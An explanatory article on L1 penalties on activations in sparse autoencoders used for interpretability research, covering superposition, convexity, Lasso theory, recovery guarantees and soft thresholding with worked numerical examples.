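# L1 regularisation of activations: why it gives exact zeros, how it underfits and how its weight is chosen

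## What is an L1 penalty on activations?

An L1 penalty on activations is a term in the training loss of a neural network. Activations are the numbers that the network's units output for a given input, and the penalty is the sum of their absolute values multiplied by a constant λ, the penalty weight. Lowering the loss therefore pulls activations towards zero, and many of them end up at exactly zero, so only a few units are active for any one input. Statisticians and signal-processing researchers adopted the same sum of absolute values in the 1990s to explain data with few terms. Its best-known recent use is in interpretability research, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. There it became the standard way to train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a language model's activations as a combination of a few parts that a person can hope to understand.

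### Why researchers want sparse activations

Breaking a neural network down neuron by neuron often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) decomposed a small language model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

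One proposed cause is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in Korean". If the model represents each feature as a direction in its activation space, and that space has n dimensions, then at most n features can have mutually perpendicular directions. The model can represent far more than n features if their directions are not all perpendicular, but then an input with one feature also registers slightly along the directions of others. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are present at once. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, add that the search for sparse decompositions does not depend on this hypothesis, because a faithful and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if part of the model's computation did not fit the hypothesis.

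If the hypothesis is right, then even if we knew all the directions, we would have to work out the strengths of many more than n features from only n numbers. In general, infinitely many combinations of strengths fit those numbers equally well. The problem is solvable only because we expect most of the strengths to be zero.

A more direct approach would be to make the language model's own neurons sparse during training. Bricken and colleagues tried this, even training models in which only one neuron was active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A toy calculation shows why. Suppose a network has a single neuron, which either fires or does not, and that four features occur equally often and never together, each followed by its own next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three words otherwise,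 so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues therefore left the language model unchanged and trained a separate network on its activations with a squared-error loss, which does not necessarily favour polysemantic neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder and its loss

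That separate network is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Let x be the vector of activations at one place in the language model, for one token (a word or piece of a word). The encoder turns x into a second, usually much longer vector f:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

W is a matrix, b and c are vectors of constants (biases), and ReLU is the function max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries of f, called latents, are never negative, and researchers hope that each one captures a single feature. The decoder rebuilds the input as Df + b. Each column of the matrix D, called the dictionary, is a direction, and the corresponding latent determines how much of that direction goes into the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues worked with vectors of 512 activations and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents.

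Training adjusts W, D, b and c together. If x stands for the vector after subtraction of b, the loss for one input is

‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁

and training minimises its average over a large number of inputs. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which for non-negative latents is just λ times their sum. A larger λ buys fewer active latents at the price of a worse reconstruction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use the same loss but write α for λ.

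The loss also requires every column of D to have length 1. Otherwise, training could halve every latent and double every column, which would halve the penalty but leave the product Df unchanged. Repeating this would make the penalty arbitrarily small without setting any latent to zero.

### L0, L1 and squared L2

Researchers want to keep the number of active latents, known as L0, small, but the loss contains L1 instead. To show why, the table gives three measures of the vector f = (3, 0, 0.5, 0, 1) and how each changes when the entry 0.5 falls to 0.4 and then to 0.

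| Measure | Definition | Original f | 0.5 → 0.4 | 0.5 → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of non-zero entries | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| L1 | sum of absolute values | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4 |
| Squared L2 | sum of squares | 10.25 | 10.16 | 10 |

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, changes the parameters in small steps whose direction depends on the slope of the loss. L0 has no useful slope. Lowering an entry from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the count at 3, as does any other change that stops short of zero, so the slope there is zero. At zero the count jumps, so the slope is undefined. Gradient descent therefore couldn't use an L0 term to determine which latents to reduce. For this reason, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report L0, averaged over inputs, as a measure of how sparse a finished SAE is, but do not train on it directly.

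The count of non-zero activations is also hard to minimise without gradient descent. The straightforward method is to try every small set of dictionary columns and check which sets can reproduce x, but 100 columns already give about 17 trillion sets of ten. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, a review of the mathematics, point out that finding the sparsest exact solution is NP-hard in general, which means that no one knows a method that is fast in every case.

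L1 falls with each small reduction of a non-zero entry, so gradient descent can reduce it. Squared L2 also falls this way, but it can penalise a sparse solution more than a dense one. The vectors (2, 0) and (1, 1) both have an L1 of 2, but their squared L2 values are 4 and 2, so a squared L2 penalty favours two weakly active latents over one strongly active latent. L1 is also convex, which makes a minimum much easier to find. Bruckstein and colleagues describe the L1 problem as in some sense the closest convex problem to minimising the count of non-zero entries.

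### Activations and weights

In statistics and much of machine learning, "L1 regularisation" usually refers to a penalty on a model's weights. An L1 penalty on activations uses the same formula but has a different effect. A weight has the same value for every input, so setting it to zero removes a connection for all of them. Activations are computed separately for each input, so a latent can be zero on a page of Korean and large on an HTTP request. An SAE can therefore use a handful of latents for each input while using nearly all of them somewhere in the data.

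The best-known penalty on weights is the Lasso, which Tibshirani (1996) proposed for linear regression in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*. It fits the coefficients by least squares while keeping the sum of their absolute values below a bound. Tibshirani wanted a compromise between subset selection and ridge regression. Choosing a subset of the predictors gives a model that is easy to interpret, but small changes in the data can produce a very different subset. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared coefficients, is more stable but sets none of them to zero. On data from prostate cancer patients, the Lasso kept three of eight clinical measurements and set the coefficients of the other five to exactly zero, so those five played no part in the prediction for any patient.

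The two kinds of penalty are still closely related. For a fixed dictionary D and a single input x, finding the f that minimises the SAE loss is a Lasso regression in which the entries of x are the observations, the columns of D are the predictors and the latents are the coefficients, with the added condition that no coefficient is negative. A penalty on activations therefore amounts to a separate Lasso for each input, so results about the Lasso carry over to sparse codes. However, an SAE's encoder has to produce f in a single step rather than solve each regression.

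### From basis pursuit to language models

In signal processing, each input had its own coefficients from the start. In *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (2001, first published in 1998), Chen, Donoho and Saunders represented a signal as a sum of waveforms from a dictionary that contained more waveforms than the signal had samples. Basis pursuit picks the exact representation whose coefficients have the smallest L1 norm, and they call its choice of waveforms "signal adaptive". On a test signal made of six waveforms, basis pursuit identified all six correctly, while minimising the L2 norm spread the signal over every waveform that overlapped with any of them. For noisy signals, they gave up exact reconstruction and minimised ½ times the squared error plus λ times the L1 norm. Because of the ½, λ in their formula corresponds to 2λ in the SAE loss above.

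Chen and colleagues used predefined dictionaries of functions such as sinusoids and wavelets. Sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced in 1996, learns the dictionary from the data, but finding the code for each input still requires a slow iterative minimisation. Predictive Sparse Decomposition, from 2008, addressed this by training a fast encoder to predict the codes. Its loss adds a third term to the squared error and L1 penalty of sparse coding, which measures the distance between each code and the encoder's prediction of it. An SAE drops the separately optimised codes and uses the encoder's output as the code.

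L1 was not the usual choice for autoencoders at first. In their review *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) remark that L1 seemed the most natural penalty, given its use in sparse coding, but that few papers on sparse autoencoders used it. Some researchers penalised the biases of the hidden units to make the units harder to activate. Some used log(1 + f²), a penalty that goes back to Olshausen and Field. Others pushed the average activation of each unit towards a small target such as 0.05. Bengio and colleagues found no clear comparison of these variants. Many autoencoders of the time also had sigmoid units, whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, so "sparse" often meant close to zero rather than exactly zero.

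The combination of ReLU and L1 became standard in 2023, when two groups applied it to language models within weeks of each other. In September, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. They had a language model write a description of each latent, then measured how well the description predicted the latent's activations on new text. The latents scored higher than directions found by older methods such as principal component analysis, although the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one. In a second experiment, the model had to complete sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and the researchers counted how many latents they had to overwrite to make it behave as if a different name had appeared. With a sparse dictionary, they needed fewer changes than with principal components.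 A dictionary trained with λ = 0 had no such advantage, which suggests that the penalty was responsible and not just the large number of latents. This is a fairly direct test of the penalty, but it covers only one task. Larger values of λ also made the SAE's reconstruction of the activations less accurate.

In October Bricken and colleagues published their much more detailed study of a one-layer model, with SAEs trained on 8 billion activation vectors. They had tried several classic dictionary-learning algorithms and chose the SAE because it could handle that much data and because it was weak. A more powerful algorithm might find features in the activations that the language model itself cannot extract, whereas an SAE is built much like one of the model's own layers and should be about as powerful. Cunningham and colleagues used the same directions for the encoder and the decoder, while Bricken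 and colleagues let them differ. A replication by Neel Nanda, published alongside the October paper, supported separate directions, because the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5.

By 2024 the L1 design was familiar enough for Rajamanoharan and colleagues to call it the "baseline SAE", and it is still used as a baseline in 2026. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested it against four newer designs on artificial activations whose true features were known. They describe two of the newer designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, as the state of the art and nearly equivalent. BatchTopK keeps only the largest latents across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The L1 SAE did best in one case, when the strength of each feature varied widely from input to input. Its dictionary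 then matched the true directions more closely than any other design's.

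## In what sense is the penalised problem convex?

Finding the best latents f for one input is a convex problem if the dictionary D is fixed, which makes a minimum easier to find, but training the dictionary and the encoder is not convex. Even with D fixed, the code with the lowest L1 penalty may not have the fewest active latents, although mathematicians have worked out conditions under which it does.

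### Convex functions

A function g is convex if, for any two points u and v and any t between 0 and 1,

g(tu + (1 − t)v) ≤ t g(u) + (1 − t) g(v)

In a graph of g, this means that a straight line between two points of the curve never passes below the curve.

For a convex function g, every local minimum is global. Suppose u is not a global minimum, so some point v has a lower value. By the convexity inequality, g is lower than g(u) everywhere between u and v, including at points arbitrarily close to u. So u is not a local minimum either. An algorithm that keeps moving downhill may be slow on a convex function, but it can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

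The L1 norm is convex because of the triangle inequality, |a + b| ≤ |a| + |b|. For each entry j,

|tu_j + (1 − t)v_j| ≤ |tu_j| + |(1 − t)v_j| = t|u_j| + (1 − t)|v_j|

and adding this up over all entries gives the definition of convexity for ‖f‖₁.

L0 is not convex, because its value at a midpoint can exceed the average of its values at the two ends. The numbers 0 and 1 have L0 values of 0 and 1, which average ½, but their midpoint, 0.5, has an L0 of 1. Bruckstein and colleagues place L0 and L1 in one family of measures, the sum of |f_j|^p for different powers p. As p approaches 0, the sum approaches the number of non-zero entries, which is L0. The measure is non-convex for every p between 0 and 1, so L1, where p = 1, is the convex member of the family closest to L0.

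### The largest convex function below L0

L1 is also the closest convex function to L0 in a more exact sense, provided the size of the latents is limited. Suppose every entry of f lies between −1 and 1. Then L1 never exceeds L0, because each non-zero entry adds at most 1 to L1 and exactly 1 to L0. L1 is the largest convex function that never exceeds L0 on this range, which makes it the convex envelope of L0 there.

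To prove this, take any convex function g that never exceeds L0 on the box, and any f in the box. Round f at random, so that each entry f_j becomes 1 (or −1 if f_j is negative) with probability |f_j| and otherwise becomes 0. The average of the rounded vectors is f, and their average number of non-zero entries is ‖f‖₁. Since g is convex, g(f) is at most the average of g over the rounded vectors. That average is at most their average L0, which is ‖f‖₁.

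*Structured sparsity-inducing norms through submodular functions* (2010) proves a more general result, in which the penalty depends on which entries are non-zero, not just how many. L1 corresponds to the special case in which every non-zero entry adds the same penalty.

The result depends on the size and shape of the region. If latents can reach 100 instead of 1, the envelope is ‖f‖₁/100, so a latent with an activation of 10 counts as a tenth of a latent. Without any limit, the largest convex function below L0 is zero everywhere, which is useless as a penalty. *Best Convex Lower Approximations of the l 0 Pseudonorm on Unit Balls* (2021) confirms that the envelope is L1 on the unit box, but finds a different function on a disc of radius 1. At the point (0.71, 0.71) on the edge of the disc, that function equals the true count of 2, while L1 is 1.41.

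### Finding the code for a fixed dictionary

For a fixed dictionary, the loss ‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁ is a convex function of f. The squared error is convex because of the identity

(ta + (1 − t)b)² = ta² + (1 − t)b² − t(1 − t)(a − b)²

whose last term is never positive. If we average two codes, we also average their reconstruction errors, so the identity applies to each entry of x − Df. The sum of two convex functions is convex. The condition f ≥ 0 does no harm, since an average of non-negative vectors is non-negative.

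The problem is the Lasso, as in the previous section, and standard solvers for quadratic programs can find its global minimum. To measure how much loss an encoder adds, researchers can freeze a trained dictionary, solve for the best possible code for an input and subtract its loss from the loss of the encoder's code.

However, the best code need not be unique. If two columns of D are identical, the reconstruction and the penalty depend only on the sum of their two latents. If both columns equal x, which has length 1, and λ = 0.2, the best sum is 0.9. The codes (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45) have the same loss, although the third has twice as many active latents.

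Ryan Tibshirani's *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) shows that the Lasso has either one solution or infinitely many. All solutions give the same reconstruction. If two solutions gave different reconstructions, the last term of the identity above would make the squared error at their midpoint lower than the average of their squared errors, while the penalty there would be no higher than the average of their penalties. The midpoint would then have a lower loss than either solution, which is impossible. Since all solutions have the same squared error and the same loss, they also have the same L1 norm.

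Two solutions can still have different supports. In an example with five observations and ten predictors, Ryan Tibshirani ran two algorithms on the same problem. One returned four non-zero coefficients and the other returned only three of those four. Anyone interpreting the support would reach different conclusions about the fourth predictor depending on which algorithm they used.

The solution is unique if the columns are in "general position", which roughly means that no column or its negative lies on a line through two others, on a plane through three others, and so on. Columns drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy this condition with probability one, however many there are. A trained dictionary is not drawn at random, but it should rarely violate the condition either.

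Near-ties are a more realistic problem. Suppose two columns have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and λ = 0.2. If the input equals the first column, the best code is (0.9, 0), and if it equals the second, the best code is (0, 0.9). The two inputs are only 0.14 apart, but their codes are 1.27 apart, about nine times as far. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found such pairs in trained SAEs. On Pythia-70M, the largest cosine similarity between two columns was about 0.99 for a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest latents, and between 0.94 and 0.96 for their own new design. They argue that some latents never become active because a one-layer encoder cannot follow such abrupt changes in the best code.

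### Where convexity stops

The loss is no longer convex once training can change the dictionary as well. The simplest example has a single input x = 1, one latent f and one column d, all scalars. The pairs (d, f) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both reconstruct x perfectly, but their midpoint (0, 0) reconstructs 0, with a squared error of 1. With the penalty included, the loss is λ at both ends and 1 at the midpoint. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so the full loss is not convex for any λ below 1.

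This example uses a negative latent, which an SAE does not allow, but swapping two latents has the same effect. Let x = (1, 0). One solution has the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the code (1, 0). The other swaps the columns and has the code (0, 1). Both reconstruct x perfectly. At the midpoint, both columns and the code are (½, ½), so the reconstruction is also (½, ½) and the squared error is ½. The columns at the midpoint are also shorter than the required length of 1, so the set of permitted dictionaries is not convex either.

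Reordering the latents gives equally good solutions, but the joint problem also has local minima that are worse than the global one. Suppose x has length 1 and the only column, d, satisfies d · x < λ/2. The best latent is then f = 0, because any positive activation would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the squared error. This remains true after any sufficiently small rotation of d, so no small change to d and f lowers the loss from 1. With d = x and f = 1 − λ/2, the loss would be λ − λ²/4, or 0.19 when λ = 0.2.

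If we fix the codes instead, fitting the dictionary is an ordinary least-squares problem, which is convex if we ignore the limit on the columns' length. Some sparse coding algorithms therefore alternate between improving the codes and improving the dictionary. Neither step raises the loss, but the procedure can still end in a local minimum like the one above.

The encoder is a second source of non-convexity, even with a fixed dictionary. Take x = 1, a decoder that outputs the latent unchanged, and an encoder with a single weight w, so that the latent is ReLU(w). The loss is

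(1 − ReLU(w))² + λ ReLU(w)

For every negative w the latent is zero and the loss is 1. Just above zero the slope is λ − 2, so for λ < 2 the loss falls to its minimum at w = 1 − λ/2. A convex function can't be flat over an interval and then fall. With λ = 0.2, the loss is 1 at w = −1 and 0.19 at w = 0.9, which average about 0.6, but the loss at their midpoint, w = −0.05, is 1. The same loss is convex as a function of the latent. The ReLU in the encoder makes it non-convex in w and creates a flat region where the gradient is zero, which is one way for a latent to become dead.

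### When the L1 solution is also the sparsest

Suppose that an input is exactly a sum of k columns, x = Df, and that we look for the exact representation with the smallest L1 norm. This is basis pursuit, and the penalised problem approaches it as λ goes to zero. Whether it finds the sparsest representation depends on how similar the columns are to each other. The usual measure is the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different columns. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, are the source of a well-known guarantee. If

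k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then f is the only sparsest representation of x and also the only one with the smallest L1 norm.

The proof is short when the columns of D have length 1, and Bruckstein and colleagues give it in full. Suppose another representation y has an L1 norm no larger than that of f, and let e = y − f. Both y and f reconstruct x, so De = 0.

1. Outside the support of f, y adds to the L1 norm. To make up for this, it has to save at least as much on the support. The k entries of e on the support must therefore account for at least half of ‖e‖₁.
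2. Since De = 0, the contribution of each column to this sum must cancel against the contributions of all the others. No other column has a cosine similarity above μ with column j, so |e_j| ≤ μ(‖e‖₁ − |e_j|). Rearranged, this means that a single entry accounts for at most a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of ‖e‖₁.
3. Together, k entries account for at most kμ/(1 + μ). For this to reach one half, k must be at least ½(1 + 1/μ). If k is smaller, no such y exists.

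The second step also shows why f is the sparsest representation. If no entry can account for more than μ/(1 + μ) of the total, e must have at least 1 + 1/μ non-zero entries. Two different representations therefore have at least that many non-zero entries between them, so if one has fewer than half that number, the other must have more than half. The theorem allows coefficients of either sign, and the guarantee still holds when f ≥ 0 is required, because this only removes competing representations.

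Activations in a language model are unlikely to be exact sums of a few columns. Bruckstein and colleagues quote a weaker result for noisy inputs. If x lies within a distance δ of Df and k < ¼(1 + 1/μ), then the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that reconstruct x to within δ has a squared distance from f of at most 4δ²/(1 − μ(4k − 1)). This code also solves the penalised problem for a suitable λ. The bound limits the error in the latents but does not guarantee the right support.

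These guarantees cover very few active latents. Consider 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the size that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose for their synthetic data. At most 768 of them can be exactly perpendicular to each other, so μ cannot be zero. For m directions in n dimensions, the Welch bound says that

μ ≥ √((m − n)/(n(m − 1)))

which comes to about 0.035. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's directions are less evenly spread. They report that a feature's largest cosine similarity with any other feature is 0.15 on average, so μ, the largest value of all, is at least 0.15. The table shows the largest number of active latents that each guarantee allows.

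| Dictionary | Coherence μ | Exact recovery without noise | Limited error with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible, 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions | 0.035 | 14 | 7 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's directions | at least 0.15 | at most 3 | at most 1 |
| Chaudhry and colleagues' TopK SAE on Pythia-70M | about 0.99 | 1 | 0 |

In the synthetic data, an average input has 34 active features. A guarantee for 34 features would require a coherence below 1/67, or about 0.015. This is less than half the lowest coherence possible for a dictionary of this size, so no such dictionary can have that guarantee.

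### Noise and the irrepresentable condition

Researchers who interpret each active latent as a feature need the right set of active latents as well as a small error. For noisy data, the best-known requirement for finding that set is the irrepresentable condition. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* shows that, apart from a technicality, this condition is necessary and sufficient for the Lasso to select the right predictors consistently.

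Under this condition, the active columns must not approximate any inactive column too well. For non-negative latents, we check this by finding the weighted sum of active columns closest to the inactive column and adding up the weights, which must total less than 1. If latents can be negative, we first multiply each weight by the sign of its latent, and the total must lie between −1 and 1.

At the best code, the penalty holds every active latent slightly below its true value, leaving a part r of the input unexplained. Each active column d satisfies d · r = λ/2, because the gain in accuracy from increasing its latent further would be balanced by the extra penalty. Without noise, r is a combination of the active columns, so an inactive column whose weights on the active columns add up to s has d · r = sλ/2. If s is above 1, switching on its latent lowers the loss even though the feature is absent.

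For example, let the active columns be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), each with a true activation of 1, and let a third column be (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). Its weights, 0.6 and 0.6, add up to 1.2. With λ = 0.2, the best code is about (0.86, 0.86, 0.07), so the third latent is active although the input does not contain its feature. Reducing λ to 0.02 lowers this false activation to about 0.007. It disappears only at λ = 0, because these three columns allow just one exact representation.

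Chaudhry and colleagues state that language-model dictionaries necessarily violate the condition because they contain so many correlated directions, which is too strong if it refers to every input. With a single active latent, the condition only requires that no other column point in exactly the same direction, which is true of any dictionary without duplicates. Whether it holds for larger supports depends on which latents are active together. Still, the near-duplicates they measured leave very little margin before it fails. If an active column has a near-duplicate with cosine similarity 0.99, the weights for the near-duplicate already add up to 0.99, and a slight resemblance to another active column can push the total above 1.

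### Why L1 usually does better than its guarantee

In practice, L1 often finds the sparsest representation even when the input has many more active columns than the coherence guarantee allows. Bruckstein and colleagues tested this on a random dictionary of 200 columns in 100 dimensions. Its coherence was 0.424, so the guarantee covered only inputs made from a single column. They generated 100 random inputs for each number of active columns, and basis pursuit recovered the sparsest representation for up to 26 active columns.

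The guarantee is conservative because it has to hold for every input, including the worst case. The proof treats every pair of columns as if it were as similar as the most similar pair, and assumes that all the overlaps add up in the same direction. If 34 latents are active, each with a strength of 1, and each of their columns has a cosine similarity of 0.15 with some inactive column, the total overlap can reach 5.1, so the inactive column looks more strongly present than any of the active ones. But two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.036 in magnitude, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. With random columns, the overlaps therefore mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.2.

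For random dictionaries, researchers have calculated where recovery typically starts to fail. Bruckstein and colleagues report that, for m much larger than n, the limit is about

n/(2 ln(m/n))

active latents. Below it, L1 almost always finds the sparsest representation if n is large, and above it L1 almost always fails. For 16,384 columns in 768 dimensions, the formula gives about 125, compared with the 3 that coherence could guarantee for the synthetic directions. It is an approximation for large problems without noise, but 34 active features would be well within the limit.

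Like random dictionaries, a dictionary of n spikes and n sinusoids has a gap between guaranteed and typical recovery. Coherence guarantees recovery only up to roughly √n active columns, but in simulations L1 typically succeeded up to about n/4. For n = 768, these limits are about 28 and 192.

Looking at larger groups of columns instead of pairs gives a stronger guarantee. The restricted isometry property requires the columns in every small group to be nearly perpendicular, so that multiplying a code by them barely changes its length. Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao proved that L1 recovers every code with k active latents if this holds closely enough for all groups of 2k columns. Random dictionaries satisfy it with high probability for much larger k than coherence allows. However, in the version that Bruckstein and colleagues quote, a single pair of columns with a cosine similarity above about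 0.65 violates it. The trained dictionaries of Pythia-70M therefore fail this test as well.

Candès and Plan (2009), in *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization*, prove an average-case result for noisy data, which allows failures on a few inputs. They assume that the support is a random set of columns and that each non-zero coefficient is equally likely to be positive or negative. The coherence only has to be below a constant divided by the logarithm of the number of columns, however many latents are active. With high probability, the Lasso then recovers the support exactly. For a random dictionary, the result covers supports of size up to order n/ln m. Part of their proof shows that the irrepresentable condition holds for most random supports, even though it fails for some.

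The theorem also requires the non-zero coefficients to be large relative to the noise. For 16,384 columns, they must be at least about 35 times as large as the standard deviation of the noise in each dimension, although Candès and Plan say that slightly stricter assumptions would reduce this to close to 4.4 times. They don't specify the constants for the coherence and the size of the support, so we can't tell from the theorem whether 34 active latents in 768 dimensions would be too many.

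Sparse autoencoders do not fit these assumptions very well. Their latents are never negative, so the overlaps cannot cancel through random signs, only through a mix of positive and negative cosine similarities between dictionary columns. Supports are not random either, because text about one subject activates related features together. If related features also have similar directions, the combinations that are hardest to separate are more common than the average-case theorems assume. But a coherence of 0.99 may come from a single pair of near-duplicates among thousands of columns, and L1 may still find the right support for inputs that involve neither of them.

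## Why does the penalty set activations exactly to zero?

Under an L1 penalty, each unit of activation adds λ to the loss, even when the latent is barely above zero. Activating a latent also lowers the squared error, but if it does so by less than λ per unit of activation, the loss is lowest with the latent at exactly zero. A squared penalty has almost no slope near zero, so it shrinks latents without setting them exactly to zero. The calculations below assume a fixed dictionary D and find the code with the lowest loss for a single input.

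### One latent

Suppose the dictionary has a single column d of length 1, and let z = d · x be the projection of the input onto it. The squared error is then

‖x − fd‖² = (z − f)² + ‖x‖² − z²

The last two terms do not depend on f, so the best latent minimises

(z − f)² + λf

over all f ≥ 0. The slope of this expression is 2(f − z) + λ, which increases with f and reaches zero at f = z − λ/2. If z is above λ/2, that value is positive and is the minimum. If z is λ/2 or less, the slope is positive for every f above zero, so the minimum is at f = 0. One formula covers both cases:

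f = max(z − λ/2, 0)

Let z be the value of a latent that would minimise the squared error alone. The L1 penalty sets the latent to exactly zero if z is within λ/2 of zero, and otherwise moves it λ/2 closer to zero than z. This is called soft thresholding. For example, let λ = 1 and z = 0.3. Raising the latent from 0 to 0.1 lowers the squared error from 0.09 to 0.04 but adds a penalty of 0.1, so the loss rises from 0.09 to 0.14. The shrinkage of the latents that stay nonzero is one way the penalty makes a model underfit.

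*An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint* (Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol, 2004) uses the same loss and gets the same threshold of λ/2. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (Bach, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) multiplies the squared error by ½, so its threshold is λ.

### Subgradients

If latents can also be negative, the penalty is λ|f|. Its graph has a corner at zero, where the slope jumps from −λ to λ, so the usual method of setting the derivative to zero fails there. Subgradients extend the idea of a slope to corners. A number s is a subgradient of a convex function g at the point u if

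g(v) ≥ g(u) + s(v − u) for every v

This means a line with slope s through the point (u, g(u)) never rises above the graph. Where the graph is smooth, only the tangent has this property. At the corner of |f|, every line through the corner with a slope between −1 and 1 does.

If 0 is a subgradient at u, the inequality becomes g(v) ≥ g(u), so u is a global minimum, and the converse also holds. At f = 0, the squared error (z − f)² has slope −2z, and the penalty's subgradients are all the numbers from −λ to λ. The subgradients of the loss therefore range from −2z − λ to −2z + λ. This range includes 0 whenever |z| ≤ λ/2, so every projection z in that interval gives a latent of exactly zero. With a smooth penalty, the loss has only one slope at f = 0, and only one value of z makes that slope zero.

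Rounding the corner even slightly removes the exact zeros. Daubechies and colleagues also solve the problem for penalties of the form λ|f|^p with p between 1 and 2. For any p above 1, the best latent is zero only if z is zero. With p = 1.1, λ = 1 and z = 0.3, the best latent is about 0.002, which is tiny but still counts as active.

The requirement that f ≥ 0 also produces exact zeros. Without a penalty, the best non-negative latent is max(z, 0), which is zero for every negative projection. The L1 penalty also zeroes projections between 0 and λ/2, including the weak positive ones that come from interference between features.

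### Three penalties compared

The table shows the best latent under three penalties, all with λ = 1. The third adds λ for every non-zero latent, whatever its size, so it penalises L0.

| Penalty | Best latent | z = 0.3 | z = 0.8 | z = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1: λf | max(z − λ/2, 0) | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Squared L2: λf² | z/(1 + λ) | 0.15 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Fixed cost: λ if f > 0 | z if z² > λ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

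L1 subtracts 0.5 from every projection and stops at zero, so the weakest latent becomes exactly zero and the other two each lose 0.5. Squared L2 halves every projection, so the strongest latent loses the most and the weakest stays active. Increasing λ in squared L2 shrinks the weakest latent but never makes it zero, and even at λ = 99 it is 0.003.

The fixed penalty leaves the strongest latent at its full value of 2.0. It sets the middle one to zero because leaving out a projection of 0.8 adds only 0.64 to the squared error, while keeping it would add a penalty of 1. With the same λ, the threshold is 0.5 for L1 and 1 for the fixed penalty. If we lowered the fixed penalty to 0.25, its threshold would also be 0.5, and the three latents would be 0, 0.8 and 2.0.

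The fixed penalty makes the latent jump at the threshold, although it looks better on these numbers. When the projection rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the latent goes from 0 to 1.01. Tibshirani objected to subset selection for this kind of instability. Soft thresholding has no such jump, and Daubechies and colleagues prove that it never moves two values further apart.

### Many latents

With several latents, what matters is how much of the input the others leave unexplained. Raising latent j slightly changes the loss at a rate of λ − 2d_j · r, where r = x − Df is the unexplained part. At the best code, as in the previous section, this rate is zero for every active latent. For an inactive latent, which can only go up, the rate just has to be zero or more:

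2d_j · r ≤ λ

Since the loss is convex in f, any code that meets these conditions for all latents is a global minimum.

A latent can therefore be zero even if its column closely resembles the input. Let λ = 1, let the columns be (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and let x = (2, 0). The input's projection onto the second column is 1.6, so the second latent would be 1.1 if that were the only column. But with both columns, the best code is (1.5, 0), because the first latent leaves a residual r = (0.5, 0), and 2d · r for the second column is 0.8, which is less than λ. If the input changes to (2, 0.5), the first latent alone would leave r = (0.5, 0.5), and 2d · r would be 1.4. This is greater than λ, so the second latent becomes active, and the best code is about (1.06, 0.56).

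The same condition gives the largest useful λ. If every latent is zero, the unexplained part is the whole input, so the all-zero code is optimal exactly when 2d_j · x ≤ λ for every j. Every latent is therefore zero once λ reaches

λ_max = 2 · max_j d_j · x

provided at least one projection is positive. With ½ before the squared error, the value is half as large. For x = (2, 0) in the example, λ_max is 4. At λ = 3.9, the code is (0.05, 0), so the latent with the largest projection is the first to become active.

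Each input has its own λ_max, but an SAE uses one λ for all of them. An input's projection can't be longer than the input itself, so the best code for any input shorter than λ/2 is all zeros, whatever the dictionary. The same λ may have little effect on a much longer input.

### The diamond and the ellipse

Tibshirani explained the zeros with a picture that textbooks still use. In it, we minimise the squared error while keeping the L1 norm at or below a limit t, instead of adding a penalty with weight λ. Bach and colleagues explain that the two versions have the same set of solutions as λ and t vary.

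With two latents, we can plot f₁ on the horizontal axis and f₂ on the vertical axis. The codes with |f₁| + |f₂| ≤ t fill a diamond whose four corners lie on the axes. Codes with equal squared error form ellipses around the code that fits best. The solution is the point where an ellipse growing outward from that code first touches the diamond. If they touch at a corner, one latent is exactly zero. A limit on the squared L2 norm gives a disc instead, which has no corners.

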